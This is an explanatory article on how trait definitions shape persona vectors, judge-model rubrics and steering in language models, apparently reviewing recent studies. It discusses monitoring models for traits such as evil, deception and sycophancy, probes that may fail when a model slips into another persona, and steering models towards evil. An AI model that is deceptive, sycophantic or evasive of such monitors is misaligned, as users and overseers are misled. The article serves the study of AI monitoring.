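# How the wording of a trait definition shapes what a behavioral probe measures

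## What is a trait probe, and where do the words come in?

A trait probe is any procedure that returns a score for a named trait of a language model, such as "evil", "deceptive" or "sycophantic" (inclined to tell users what they want to hear). Some trait probes compute the score from numbers inside the model as it runs. Others use only the model's output, which a second language model grades against written criteria. Researchers use the scores to monitor how further training changes a model and to filter harmful examples out of training data. They can also use much the same methods to push a model towards or away from a trait.

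Researchers can't look up where "evil" sits in a model, so they describe evil in a few sentences and build a probe from that description. Psychologists who measure traits in people have a similar problem, and two of their terms are useful here. A construct is the attribute a researcher wants to measure, such as sycophancy, as distinct from any score. An operationalization is the concrete procedure used to measure the construct, such as a particular set of prompts, questions and grading rules. One construct can have many operationalizations, and they don't necessarily agree.

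### Activations, linear probes and judge models

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of several thousand numbers for each token. This list is called the activation, and papers usually write it as h. It is a vector, so it has a length and a direction. Many properties seem to correspond to directions in the space of activations, though usually no single number stands for a property such as malice or honesty. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, list refusal, sentiment, truth and political belief among the examples earlier researchers found.

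A linear probe is a small classifier that relies on this. It multiplies each coordinate of h by a weight and adds up the results, and a high sum counts as "trait present". To find the weights, a researcher collects activations from texts labeled, for example, "honest" and "dishonest", and trains the weights to separate the two groups. To find a trait vector, which many papers call a persona vector, the researcher averages the activations in each group and subtracts one average from the other. Karny and colleagues point out that this needs less data and no training. Both methods require someone to first sort the texts by a word such as "honest".

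A judge model is an ordinary language model that receives an answer and a rubric (the written criteria and the scale) and returns a number. It can serve as a behavioral trait probe on its own. The procedure that produces trait vectors also relies heavily on a judge model.

### From a word to a vector

*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) sets out the method, and other groups have since rebuilt it, with few changes, for very different purposes. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi et al., 2026) looks for the components of a model that produce a persona. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) examines how early in training the vectors form. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) tests how pushing a model towards a trait affects its answers and grading on school exercises. Karny and colleagues built an interface that forecasts a chatbot's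 character for the person designing it.

A trait probe begins with a name and a description. Izawa and colleagues define "evil" as setting out to hurt and manipulate people, motivated by "malice and hatred". Their definition also includes using deception and cruelty as tools, taking pleasure in human pain, and putting the destruction of humans above all other goals. This is a rather exaggerated kind of evil, and it excludes an official who ruins lives out of indifference or a fanatic who believes that the harm serves a good cause.

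Each trait then gets five contrastive pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's first message. In the first "evil" pair that Izawa and colleagues print, one prompt contains an instruction to "demonstrate evil intentions" and show malice, and the other contains an instruction to keep responses "ethical, helpful, and focused on human wellbeing". The other four pairs vary the phrasing and borrow from the trait's definition. For instance, one includes satisfaction in human pain, and another includes the use of deception and cruelty.

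Every prompt meant to induce evil opens with "You are a Evil assistant". The wrong article suggests a template with a slot for the trait's name, and the sycophancy prompts do open with "You are a Sycophancy assistant". The model's learned associations with the bare word therefore enter the measurement alongside the careful definition. Izawa and colleagues label the opposing prompts "neutral", but each opens with "You are a helpful assistant" and continues with instructions to be kind, compassionate or honest. The contrast is therefore between evil and benevolence, and neither side includes an assistant that is indifferent or merely competent.

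The model then answers questions under both kinds of prompt. With five pairs of prompts and the usual 20 questions, this gives 200 answers. Karny and colleagues used 40 questions and got 400 answers. Izawa and colleagues and Moskvoretskii and colleagues keep a separate set of 20 questions for evaluation, so that they do not test a vector on the questions that produced it. Which forms of a trait can appear in the answers depends on the questions. For example, one of Moskvoretskii and colleagues' questions for "evil" is about finding a neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside, and an answer to it can easily involve theft but is less likely to involve torment.

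A model instructed to be evil may refuse, write something tame, or ramble, so a judge model, GPT-4.1-mini in all these studies, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues and Wu and Henriksson also have it score coherence, and they discard answers that score below 50 on either scale. Karny and colleagues keep an answer from the positive prompt if its trait score is above 50 and an answer from the negative prompt if it is below 50. This filter makes the signal cleaner, but it also means that the rubric, as the judge applies it, determines which answers count as evil before anyone looks at an activation.

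Human checks on this step are encouraging but not very demanding. Moskvoretskii and colleagues showed two people pairs of answers, one rated below 20 by the judge and the other above 70, and the people agreed with the judge 91% of the time. These pairs are easy to tell apart, so the agreement is weak evidence that the judge is reliable for answers near the cutoff of 50.

What remains is arithmetic. For each surviving answer, the researchers average the activations at a chosen layer over all the tokens of the answer. They average again over all the answers with the trait, do the same for the answers without it, and subtract:

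v = mean(h with trait) − mean(h without trait)

Suppose activations had only three coordinates, and the evil answers averaged (2, 1, 0) while the benevolent ones averaged (0, 1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives v = (2, 0, −1). The middle coordinate drops out because its average is the same in both groups. Any average difference between the groups stays in, whether or not anyone would call it evil. If the evil answers are also ruder, more dramatic or less informative than the benevolent ones, v will contain some rudeness, drama and lack of information. The subtraction can't separate these from malice, so the only protection is in how people write the pairs and choose the questions.

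### Who chose the words

The recipe is mostly automatic, but at six points a person or a language model had to choose a wording.

| Wording | In the "evil" example | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Evil", at the head of every trait-inducing prompt | The researchers, who decide which traits to study |
| Description | Harm to humans out of malice and hatred | The researchers; Moskvoretskii and colleagues use a shorter version |
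| Positive pole | Show malice, suggest ways to cause suffering | Chen and colleagues for "evil"; GPT-5 for two other traits that Izawa and colleagues added |
| Negative pole | Be ethical, kind and helpful | The same writers; Wu and Henriksson name this pole "good" |
| Questions | What to do with a lost wallet | Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote all 40 per trait for Karny and colleagues |
| Rubric | 0 for no trait, 100 for a strong presence | Moskvoretskii and colleagues adapted one from Chen and colleagues |

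Language models helped write several of these rows, and a rewrite can add material that nobody asked for. Moskvoretskii and colleagues needed prompts for base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn the system prompts into descriptions of a character named Alex. The evil Alex treats his actions as moves on a chessboard and speaks with quiet malice. The original instructions did not require him to be calculating or soft-spoken, or the description to read like a thriller. There is reason to think such changes matter, because the same team found that description, dialogue and narration all gave vectors that steer towards evil, but each emphasized different facets of it.

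A trait's name can also change after the measurement. Wu and Henriksson list "good" as the opposite of "evil" and "empathetic" as the opposite of "apathetic". But they call a model pushed away from evil an "empathetic" scorer, when by their own list it should be a "good" one. The slip is small and easy to make, because the vector is several thousand numbers with no label to check the name against.

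### Reading and steering

A trait vector v has two uses. To read a trait, a researcher takes an activation h from some new text and computes the dot product h·v by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. With the toy vector (2, 0, −1), an activation of (1, 5, 0) scores 2 and an activation of (0, 5, 2) scores −2. Karny and colleagues read traits from the last token of a chatbot's system prompt, before the chatbot replies, and display the scores in a diagram. A longer v gives larger numbers, so raw scores for different traits are not comparable, and they normalize the scores before displaying them.

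Karny and colleagues found that online participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the team could analyze, meaning that participants' expectations differed from the projections onto the trait vectors. This definition treats the vectors as correct. If the vector for empathy, say, measures something other than empathy, some of the participants may have been right.

To steer, a researcher changes the activation while the model is writing, replacing h with

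h + αv

where α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the output towards the trait and a negative α pushes it towards whatever the writers chose as the opposite. Wu and Henriksson did this with α at 2 and −2 to models that were grading short answers by school pupils, which other models had simulated. Graders pushed towards "evil" tended to mark more harshly, and graders pushed the other way more leniently. In one model, gpt-oss-20b, the push away from evil raised the average mark by 0.233 on a scale from 0 to 1. Too strong a push damages the text itself, and Izawa and colleagues found that coherence collapses sooner when they amplify a trait than when they suppress it.

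Steering shows that the direction affects what the model does, which reading alone cannot show. To check that not just any direction would work, Moskvoretskii and colleagues also steered with random vectors and with vectors made from the same answers after shuffling the labels "with trait" and "without trait". The real vectors moved the trait score 3 to 10 times as much as these controls, which is good evidence that v carries the contrast between the two groups of answers. It doesn't show which part of the contrast moves the score, since a vector made mostly of rudeness would also have a larger effect than a shuffled one. The same model, using the same description, both filtered the original answers and scores the steered text, so a flaw in the description would affect both the vector and its test.

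### One word, several scores

The problem remains even if we drop the vectors and score only behavior. For example, firms that measure "hallucination", the usual word for a model stating false things as fact, publish numbers that look comparable but are not.

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual questions on which a model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives this definition of the hallucination rate:

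hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right, guesses wrongly on 9 and declines 1 has a hallucination rate of 9 out of 10, or 90%, though only 9% of its responses are wrong. A weaker model that gets 40 right, guesses wrongly on 12 and declines 48 has a rate of 12 out of 60, or 20%, even though it gives more false answers. The rate is a sensible measure of how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it does not have the right one, but a poor guide to how often a user will read something false. That frequency is the rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not get right, which for the stronger model is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

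Artificial Analysis reports accuracy separately, as the share of all questions answered correctly. In autumn 2026, it listed Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy, at 68%.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has been scored on two tests of "hallucination". Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On an internal benchmark, OpenAI reported rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. Both tests rank Astra ahead of Sol, but their figures cannot otherwise be compared because outsiders do not know what the internal benchmark counts. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), two Stanford researchers say that Astra's technical documentation does not even give the number of test items. OpenAI also reports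 a "capability-hallucination evaluation", which concerns the model's misleading claims about its own abilities. The trait-vector studies use the word in yet another sense. Izawa and colleagues define hallucination as making up facts in order to appear more knowledgeable, a motive that counting wrong answers cannot establish.

Astra's launch also illustrates reliability, which is how far a score stays the same when incidental features of the measurement change. Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's internal hallucination figure went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% within about a day. OpenAI told her that most evaluations have a few percentage points of noise, depending on the exact model version, the surrounding software and the particular run. Noise of that size is about as large as the 4.2% figure itself.

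Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct it is named for. A score can be reliable without being valid. The model with 90 right answers could score 90% on the test every week, and a reader who took that for the share of its statements that are false would be off by a factor of ten each time. That mistake is easy to find because the formula is public and has three terms. A similar mistake is harder to find with a trait vector for "evil", because the definition is spread over ten prompts, 20 questions and a rubric, and a judge model may be biased toward certain expressions of the trait.

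## Does rewording the contrast change the internal direction?

A trait vector includes every average difference between the two groups of answers, so rewording the prompts should change its direction. For instance, if only the positive prompt reads like a thriller, the vector includes the tone, the role-play and some of the vocabulary as well as the malice.

Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

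cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2-7B, for example, their cosine is usually within about 0.03 of zero. A cosine of 0.5 is therefore far above chance, but the vectors still differ considerably, because only a quarter (0.5²) of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

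### A worked example

Suppose that only two coordinates of the activation mattered, one for harmful intent and one for theatrical tone, and that neutral answers averaged (0, 0). A melodramatic definition of evil produces answers that average (1, 1), while a cold, clinical definition produces answers that average (1, 0). Because the neutral average is zero, these averages are also the two trait vectors, and their cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71. An actor's exaggerated telling of a harmless ghost story, at (0, 1), scores 1 on the first vector and 0 on the second.

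If we keep the cold definition and change only the negative pole, from "neutral" to "warmly benevolent", we need a third coordinate for warmth. The neutral answers are at (0, 0, 0) and the benevolent ones at (0, 0, 1). The evil prompts are unchanged, but the vector goes from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, −1), and the cosine between the two vectors is again 0.71.

The scores change in odd ways. A charming con artist at (1, 0, 1) drops from 1 on the old vector to 0 on the new one, the same score as a neutral assistant. A brusque clerk who means no harm, at (0, 0, −1), rises from 0 to 1, the same score as the cold villain.

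A shared negative pole can also make two definitions look more alike than they are. Against the benevolent pole, the melodramatic and cold definitions give (1, 1, −1) and (1, 0, −1). Their cosine rises from 0.71 to 0.82 only because both directions now include a lack of warmth.

### What writers put at the two poles

As with "evil", negative prompts often describe the opposite of the trait rather than its absence. Karny and colleagues did this deliberately. One of their negative prompts tells the model to respond with detachment and treat the person's emotional state as irrelevant, which is colder behavior than simply answering the question. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits and defines both ends of each scale, with a "Low:" clause for the bottom, so readers can at least see whether the contrast is an opposite or an absence.

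Some of the poles that Moskvoretskii and colleagues print include material from other traits. The opposite of their humorous Alex believes that communication exists to transmit information accurately and efficiently, so the "humorous" vector may include some inefficiency. Their impolite Alex says exactly what he thinks, and so does the honest Alex they contrast with the sycophantic one. The wording of the poles could therefore add bluntness to the "impolite" vector and subtract it from the "sycophantic" vector.

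The usual recipe partly protects against this by averaging over five pairs of prompts. In the toy example, if one prompt in five were melodramatic and the rest cold, the average would be (1, 0.2), and its cosine with the cold vector would be 0.98. But averaging can't remove anything that all five prompts share. If all five are melodramatic, the result is still (1, 1). All five also tell the model to be something other than its usual self, so averaging can't remove any effect of that instruction either.

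Some evidence suggests that trait vectors share such a component. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps many personas inside several models and finds that they differ mainly in their distance from the model's default assistant character. It also includes vectors for 240 traits, from "speculative" to "acerbic", made with the usual contrastive prompts.

Izawa and colleagues found something similar in attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They measured how much each head contributed to the vectors for six traits, including evil, humor and chronic helplessness, which have little in common except that each affects the model's manner. The same three heads contributed most to all six traits in Qwen2.5-7B, and another three did so in Llama-3.1-8B. They call these heads "Style Modulation Heads". Switching off the main contributing heads in Qwen sharply lowered the trait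 scores but had little effect on a test of general knowledge.

One head can write many different directions, so traits that share a head can still have different vectors, and this overlap does not make "evil" merely a style. Izawa and colleagues also found that when they amplified harmful traits, steering only these heads sometimes damaged knowledge and instruction-following more than steering the whole activation. They concluded that harmful responses "are not just stylistic artifacts".

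### Seven prompt types in Llama 2

The most detailed measurements of how far the direction moves come from a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025). Braun built vectors for 36 behaviors in Llama 2-7B-Chat from layer 13 activations. Each behavior has a dataset of questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the behavior. The behaviors include narcissism, power-seeking, an interest in music and a belief in average utilitarianism.

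Braun varied three ingredients of the prompts:

- **Prefilled answer.** The prompt ends with an answer already in place. The positive version has the answer that shows the behavior, and the negative version has the other one.
- **Instruction.** The prompt opens by telling the model to answer as someone who has the trait, or as someone who has its opposite.
- **Five examples.** The prompt contains five questions with answers that show the behavior, or five with answers that do not.

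Three ingredients can be combined in eight ways, but a prompt with none of them has no contrast, which leaves seven. Braun trained each vector on 250 pairs and tested it on 500 questions. The activation came from the answer token if the prompt was prefilled, and otherwise from the last token of the prompt, just before the model would answer.

Vectors for the same behavior had cosines ranging from 0.07 to 0.86, depending on which prompt types Braun compared:

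| Vectors compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Any two prompt types | 0.07 to 0.86 |
| Both prefilled | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| Both prefilled, each with an instruction, examples or both | 0.61 to 0.86 |
| Neither prefilled | 0.32 to 0.44 |

The lowest figures must come from comparing a prefilled type with one that isn't prefilled. Braun explains them by noting that producing an answer and producing what follows an answer are different tasks, so the model computes different things at the two tokens. This difference has little to do with how a trait is worded.

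The other rows are more relevant because they compare activations from the same kind of token. Among the prefilled types, the three with an instruction or examples all have cosines of at least 0.61 with each other, so the lowest cosine, 0.25, must involve the plain version. Adding words that describe or illustrate the behavior can therefore change the vector's direction substantially, even when the question and the final answer token stay the same. In the last row, the prompt conveys the desired behavior through a description, five demonstrations or both, and no two of the resulting vectors have a cosine above 0.44.

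### Could it be noise?

Two vectors from the same prompts would also differ somewhat if each came from a different sample of questions. Braun measured this variation for the plain prefilled type by computing a reference vector from 500 pairs and comparing it with vectors from smaller random subsets, 25 times for each size. For most behaviors, the average cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

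These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because every subset is part of the reference it is compared with. A rough correction treats each vector as a true direction plus random noise whose squared length is inversely proportional to the number of pairs. If a behavior only just reaches 0.9 with 100 of the 500 pairs, two vectors from separate batches of 250 should then have a cosine of about 0.89. Braun reports higher agreement, above 0.99 within a prompt type with 200 to 500 samples. Either way, noise explains only a small part of a drop to 0.4 or 0.25.

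The instruction-based prompts without a prefilled answer were even more stable. With only 10 pairs, their vectors had an average cosine above 0.95 with the reference for most behaviors. Braun takes this as a sign that instructions bring out a behavior more consistently. The stability may also arise because every pair for a given behavior opens with the same two instructions. Whatever those instructions add to the activations is the same in every pair, so the vector stabilizes with few pairs even if much of it reflects the instructions' particular wording. Drawing new questions can't reveal this, because the instructions don't change.

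The instructions in Braun's appendix use quite specific opposites. The opposite of average utilitarianism is total utilitarianism, rather than indifference to utility. The opposite of cooperating with other AIs is putting autonomy and ethical constraints first. The negative instructions for narcissism and for power-seeking both ask for humility, so the wording alone gives the two vectors some shared content, apart from any associations the model itself makes. A language model drafted these texts and Braun edited them, and another draft could easily have contained different opposites.

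### Similar averages, different questions

Despite the different directions, the vectors steered about equally well on average. Braun measured how much steering raised the model's preference for the answer that shows the behavior. All seven types raised it, and none was clearly best. Behaviors that were easy to steer with one type tended to be easy to steer with the others, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of types.

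The agreement was much weaker on individual questions. Vectors trained on five examples even correlated negatively with many of the others, so they tended to work better on questions where those others worked worse. Depending on the prompt type, 29% to 43% of the test questions moved in the wrong direction. Every test question used the plain prefilled format, which Braun notes may favor vectors trained on that format.

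Braun concludes that the different prompts give different linear approximations of one underlying representation, and that this representation, "not the wording of the prompt", makes steering unreliable. This is a reasonable claim about steering, since vectors that point in different directions can have similar average effects. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to read a trait score for a particular conversation.

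There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the exact numbers. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, is small and old by the standards of late 2026. The seven prompt types also differ in format, and Braun did not compare paraphrases of the same instruction.

### Formats of "evil" in newer models

Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran a comparable test on two much more recent open models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, comparing both the directions and the steering. For the trait "evil", they made one vector from descriptions of Alex, one from short dialogues in which Alex speaks next, and one from stories that the model had to continue. The cosine between any two of these vectors was below 0.5 in both models. For comparison, vectors from the earliest usable stage of OLMo's training had a cosine of about 0.3 with the final ones.

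What makes this result persuasive is a second comparison. The team replaced the judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and repeated the extraction for OLMo with the same prompts:

| OLMo-3-7B "evil" vectors | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Descriptions, two judges | 0.99 |
| Stories, two judges | 0.98 |
| Dialogues, two judges | 0.93 |
| Descriptions and stories | 0.48 |
| Descriptions and dialogues | 0.47 |
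| Stories and dialogues | 0.43 |

The last three rows also use a different judge for each vector, but the first three show that this makes little difference. Changing the judge also left the cosine at 0.93 or higher for the other traits. At least with these two judges, the text that brings out the trait affects the direction far more than which model filters the answers.

Noise is a bigger worry here than in Braun's experiment. Only 14% of the dialogue pairs passed the filter, compared with 28% for stories and 72% for descriptions, so the dialogue vector is based on the least data. Some of the distance between the vectors may also reflect which model helped write the examples, not just their format. GPT-5.1 helped write the dialogues, while a version of Llama-3-8B with its refusals removed drafted the sample stories. The researchers then edited both.

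Averaged over the three test formats, the description vector raised OLMo's evil score by 12.8 points out of 100, the story vector by 12.2 and the dialogue vector by 9.9. Even when the test was a dialogue, the story vector raised the score more than the dialogue vector did, by 25.5 points compared with 18.8.

The kind of evil changed with the format, though. In OLMo, the description vector produced more attacks by people with wounded pride, while the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of ideals and very little sadism. In Apertus, the dialogue vector made sadism more common, so a format's effect on the kind of evil doesn't seem to carry over from one model to another.

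### The same trait in another character

Most trait vectors come from a model in its usual role as an assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* used prompts to give the model various personas and extracted the trait vectors again under each one. The representation of a trait such as assertiveness depended materially on the persona, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas.

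This study also covers both directions and downstream effects. Where the representations differed more, steering results and probe accuracy also differed more. A probe built on the default assistant may get worse as the model moves away from that character, according to the study. This would be awkward for monitoring, because people would particularly want to monitor a model that has slipped into another character.

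The experiment varies the context around the trait, not its definition. It is still evidence about wording, because the persona also enters through a prompt. It also suggests that a careful definition would not determine the direction on its own. In the toy example, the same cold definition might give (1, 0) when the model is an assistant and something else when it is already playing a pirate.

### A different writer for the prompts

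The closest thing to a paraphrase test is a small experiment in *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They built vectors for both ends of each Big Five personality dimension, using contrastive prompts that a language model wrote from short trait descriptions. "Outgoing", for instance, meant socially energetic, talkative and assertive. They then had other models write the prompts and used the resulting vectors to steer the same target model, Llama-3-8B.

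| Writer of the prompts | Mean score on PersonalityBench |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 9.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 9.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1B-Instruct | 8.93 |

Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that the method does not depend on any one writer. The scores are close, but the writers differ more in how much they improve on simply prompting the model to have the personality, which scored 8.39. Claude's prompts improved on that score by 1.21 and the smallest Qwen's by 0.54, less than half as much, so a better writer appears to help quite a lot.

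This experiment compared only downstream scores. It did not measure the cosines between different writers' vectors, and Braun's results show why one can't infer them from similar steering. The writers differ in skill as well as wording, so rewrites of equal quality would be a cleaner test.

### The case that activation scores are stable

Some researchers see activations as a remedy for sensitivity to wording. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) first illustrate the weaknesses of questionnaires with a model that rates itself 2 out of 5 on "Gets anxious easily" but 3 on "Tends to worry a lot". When the model answers an open question about anxiety, a judge model gives it 3.7.

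Their alternative uses a positive, a negative and a neutral prompt for each trait. Alongside the usual trait vector v, it needs a second vector, n, which runs from the average activation under the negative prompt to the average under the neutral one. The method then works out how far along v the neutral prompt lies:

c = (n·v) / (v·v)

A judge scores the answers to the positive and negative prompts, and the model's trait score is

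score = negative score + c × (positive score − negative score)

If the judge gives the negative answers 10 and the positive ones 90, and the neutral prompt lies 40% of the way from negative to positive, the score is 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 42. Ma and colleagues report that, across a range of models, these scores are substantially more stable than those from existing methods, even when they vary the questionnaire or the role the model plays.

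This is evidence against the idea that activation-based scores are too fragile to be useful. The method probably reduces noise by averaging over many inputs and repeated answers, and by measuring the neutral prompt against two reference points instead of relying on one self-rating.

But the score can stay the same even when the direction changes. Suppose the negative prompt is at (0, 0) and the neutral one is at (0.2, 0.2). If one wording puts the positive prompt at (1, 0) and another puts it at (0, 1), the two directions are perpendicular, yet c is 0.2 for both. The score can also change with the wording. With the neutral prompt at (0.2, 0), the cold definition from the earlier example gives c = 0.2 and the melodramatic one gives 0.1. Because the formula allows both outcomes, the stability that Ma and colleagues found is an empirical result about their prompts and models.

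Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument, but it assumes that each trait has a single direction along which its score changes roughly linearly, so it can't show that two descriptions of a trait would lead to the same direction. They are more careful about what the score means in the published paper than in the preprint. In the preprint, they contrasted performed personas with "intrinsic dispositions". In the published version, they replaced that term with "protocol-conditioned behavioral bias", conceding that the measured tendency depends on the procedure.

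*From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) provides a different kind of evidence for stability, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper identified features related to personality and then paraphrased the test texts. For the conscientiousness feature, the gap between contrasting behaviors was 316 out of 500 pairs on the original texts and 329 after paraphrasing, so the feature hardly depended on the exact phrasing.

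This result makes it less likely that such features merely detect particular words. But the paraphrasing came after the features were chosen, so it tests whether a finished probe still works on reworded text, not whether a reworded definition would have led to the same probe.

### The missing paraphrase test

Very few studies, if any, seem to have directly tested whether paraphrasing a trait description changes the direction of the resulting vector. Such a test would paraphrase one description several times, build a vector from each version and compare the directions, keeping everything else fixed, including the questions, the negative pole, the judge and the layer. Work on deception probes, where the choice of instruction pair matters a great deal, is a partial exception.

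Without this test, it remains uncertain how far an ordinary rewording turns the vector. Braun and Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide good evidence that a change of format turns it a long way, often to a cosine below 0.5. Replacing "malice and hatred" with "a wish to hurt people" is a much smaller change, and the cosine might well stay above 0.9. Replacing a sadist with an indifferent official changes the meaning as well as the words, so a large turn would be the correct result.

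The test would also take little extra work, because the usual five pairs of prompts for a trait already differ in wording. Researchers could compute a separate vector from each pair, instead of pooling the answers, and measure how well the five agree. With 20 questions, each vector would use up to 20 answers per pole, and Braun's instruction-based vectors were already stable with 10. The 240 traits in *The Assistant Axis*, with five pairs each, would allow 2,400 comparisons between vectors for the same trait.

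## If two vectors steer a model alike, do they measure the same thing?

Two vectors that steer a model alike don't necessarily measure the same thing. Braun's prompt types gave vectors that pointed in different directions but steered about equally well on average. This may be because part of a steering vector has no effect on what the model writes. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make this argument mathematically in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. They call steering vectors "non-identifiable", meaning that nobody can tell from the effects of steering which of many vectors is the right one.

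The argument is basically sound, though the experiments support it less well than the paper suggests. The argument also has an awkward consequence for anyone who uses such a vector to monitor a model.

### The part of a vector that does nothing

To choose the next token, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits. If we change one coordinate of the activation h at a middle layer by a tiny amount, many of the logits change too. The Jacobian, J, is a table of these sensitivities. It has a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each coordinate of h, and each entry is the rate at which that token's logit rises as that coordinate increases. For a small push αv,

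change in logits ≈ αJv

Now suppose that some other vector v₀ has no effect on the logits, so Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ steers exactly as v does. The vectors with Jv₀ = 0 make up the null space of J. Any multiple of v₀ is also in the null space, so if there is one such vector, there are infinitely many vectors that steer like v.

Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the model's computations are smooth enough for J to exist, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out differences in the trait, and that at least one direction affects the output. These assumptions don't guarantee a null space, which also requires that fewer independent directions affect the output than there are coordinates. With about 50,000 tokens and 4,000 coordinates, J has many more rows than columns, so there may be no direction with exactly zero effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect many directions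 to have almost no effect, because outputs vary in relatively few ways. This is plausible, but small effects can still add up if v₀ is long.

J also depends on the prompt, so v₀ has to be in J's null space for every prompt on which the two vectors are supposed to agree. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe what happens if all prompts share a null space, but they don't compute J to check whether the prompts share one.

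Another limit is the linear approximation, whose error grows roughly with α². It works well for weak steering but may be poor for steering strong enough to visibly change a model's character. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes "activation plateaus", regions where small changes to an activation have little effect on later layers. A direction that seems to have no effect at low strength could therefore have a large effect at high strength.

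### What the experiments found

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each trait they wrote 50 pairs of prompts, such as a request for a formal message and a request for a casual one on the same topic, and computed v by the usual subtraction. They then added random vectors perpendicular to v and compared the text the model wrote with and without them. They scored each text from 0 to 1 using lists of words typical of the trait, sentence length and other features of style.

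They report the differences as Cohen's d:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

If texts average 0.90 for formality under one vector and 0.89 under another, and scores typically vary by 0.10 from text to text, d is 0.1. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

In one version of the paper, with three traits (formality, politeness and humor), the mean d was 0.08 in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama. In another, with five traits, it was about 0.12 to 0.13. The five-trait version also compares vectors from two extraction methods. Their cosines ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet d stayed below 0.27. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that very different directions can have practically the same effect on behavior.

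### Did the original vectors steer at all?

A small d between two vectors is informative only if both vectors noticeably change the model's score. Suppose an unsteered model scores 0.89 for formality, v raises the score to 0.90, and the altered vector raises it to 0.895. Every d would be tiny, including those between each vector and no steering.

The paper has no table comparing trait scores under v with scores under no steering. But the three-trait version reports that the random perpendicular vector, used alone, achieved 96% to 102% of v's score. If these vectors were in the null space, they should have had no effect by themselves, and the figure should be near zero. The most likely explanation is that steering hardly changes the scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath mention scores close to the top of the scale. For formality, they describe a difference of about 0.022 as less than 2.5%, which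 implies an average of around 0.9 out of 1 and so little room for any vector to raise it.

The perturbations may also have been too small to matter. The random vector starts with a length of 1, and the written procedure scales it so that the new vector is about as long as v. But adding a perpendicular vector always makes v longer, by Pythagoras' theorem:

|v + v⊥|² = |v|² + |v⊥|²

So the new vector is about as long as v only if v⊥ is short. For example, if the new vector is at most 5% longer than v, its cosine with v is at least 0.95. Two vectors that close should steer the model alike whether or not J has a null space.

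Even without this rescaling, a push of length 1 may be small. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, reports a typical activation length of about 50 at layer 10 in unquantized models, so a push of length 1 would be 2% of that. The study used pushes of 9% to 14%. But models differ, and a push of length 2 was enough for the version of Llama it used. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) therefore sets each push as a fraction of the activation's length, which would make results like these easier to interpret.

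In the comparison of extraction methods, the two vectors have a cosine of −0.54, which puts them 123° apart, so the problem of tiny perturbations doesn't arise. They could still have the same effect, but only if most of each vector doesn't affect the output. Take two vectors of length 1, and let p be the part that does affect the output, which must be the same in both. The remaining parts can at most point in opposite directions, so the cosine is at least 2|p|² − 1. For a cosine of −0.54, |p|² can be at most 0.23, so at least 77% of each vector's squared length would have to be inert. This is possible, but a simpler explanation is that neither vector steered the model much, which we can't rule out without the unsteered scores.

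### A more sensitive test

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared logits, which don't depend on word lists. They added a perpendicular vector as long as v and measured how far the logits moved. They then divided this by the distance between the logits under v and those under a random vector. The ratio was between 0.49 and 0.90, and they take values below 1 as support for their theory.

Values below 1 are what one would expect anyway. Write a for the size of v's effect on the logits and b for the size of a random vector's effect. Adding the perpendicular vector moves the logits by b. Replacing v with a random vector removes one effect and adds another, so if the two are unrelated, it moves the logits by √(a² + b²). The ratio is then

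b / √(a² + b²)

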